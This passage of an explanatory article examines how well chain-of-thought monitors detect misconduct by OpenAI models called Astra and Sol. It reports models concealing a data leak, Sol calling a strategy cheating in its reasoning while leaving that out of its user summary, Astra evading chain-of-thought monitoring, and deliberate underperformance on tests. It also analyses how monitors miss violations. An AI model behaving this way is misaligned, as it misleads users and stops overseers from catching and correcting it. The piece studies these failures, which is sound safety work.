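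A higher monitorability score on a particular test doesn't always mean that a model is more open, because scores also depend on the monitor and on how the model misbehaves. In one environment, Astra got a better action-only score than Sol partly because it concealed a data leak less skilfully. In another, the difference at medium effort came mostly from the monitor missing something in two of Sol's traces.

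Lower monitorability also makes other safety results less certain. OpenAI simulated Astra and Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks and looked for misconduct using a monitor that judged the chain of thought. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less. For that to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch Astra's misconduct less than half as often as Sol's (34/73 = 47%). Tests of the models' actions also favoured Astra, so better behaviour probably accounts for much of the difference.

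OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text, which supports the argument from necessity. The risk may therefore be largely limited to misconduct that the model can carry out without written reasoning, although the range of such misconduct is growing. The trend may be continuing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a summary in which OpenAI reported that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

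### Can the full reasoning mislead a monitor?

According to the magazine Exame, which attributes the figures to an OpenAI system card, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse as a monitor in an AISI security simulation when it could read the chain of thought. It missed 51% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation when given the actions and the full chain of thought, compared with 19% when given only the actions. Exame adds that the card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation for the worse detection.

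Without a false-alarm rate, these figures don't fully describe the monitor's performance. The reasoning might have made it more lenient towards all agents, which would also reduce false alarms on harmless ones. But that would rarely compensate for the lower recall. With the full reasoning, recall was 0.49, so g-mean² couldn't exceed 0.49 even with no false alarms. The monitor that saw only actions had a recall of 0.81, so its g-mean² would be at least 0.49 unless it wrongly flagged about 40% or more of the harmless records.

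In other tests, however, access to the chain of thought helped monitors. AISI found that monitors of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were significantly less reliable when they saw only actions than when they used the reasoning, according to the news site Forkast. Sol often described a strategy as cheating in its chain of thought but left it out of its summary for the user. In OpenAI's standard tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought also did substantially better on average than those that saw only actions.

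AISI suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's standard tests also used one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to monitor Astra. The kind of misconduct may matter more. A monitor can rarely tell from actions alone whether a hint influenced an answer or whether a model deliberately did badly on a test, so the reasoning can add evidence. When the violation is visible in the actions, the reasoning may mainly add a justification that the monitor accepts. This would fit both sets of results, but it remains a hypothesis.

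An obvious next step would be to repeat AISI's comparison with a monitor from another company. Exame reports that OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.
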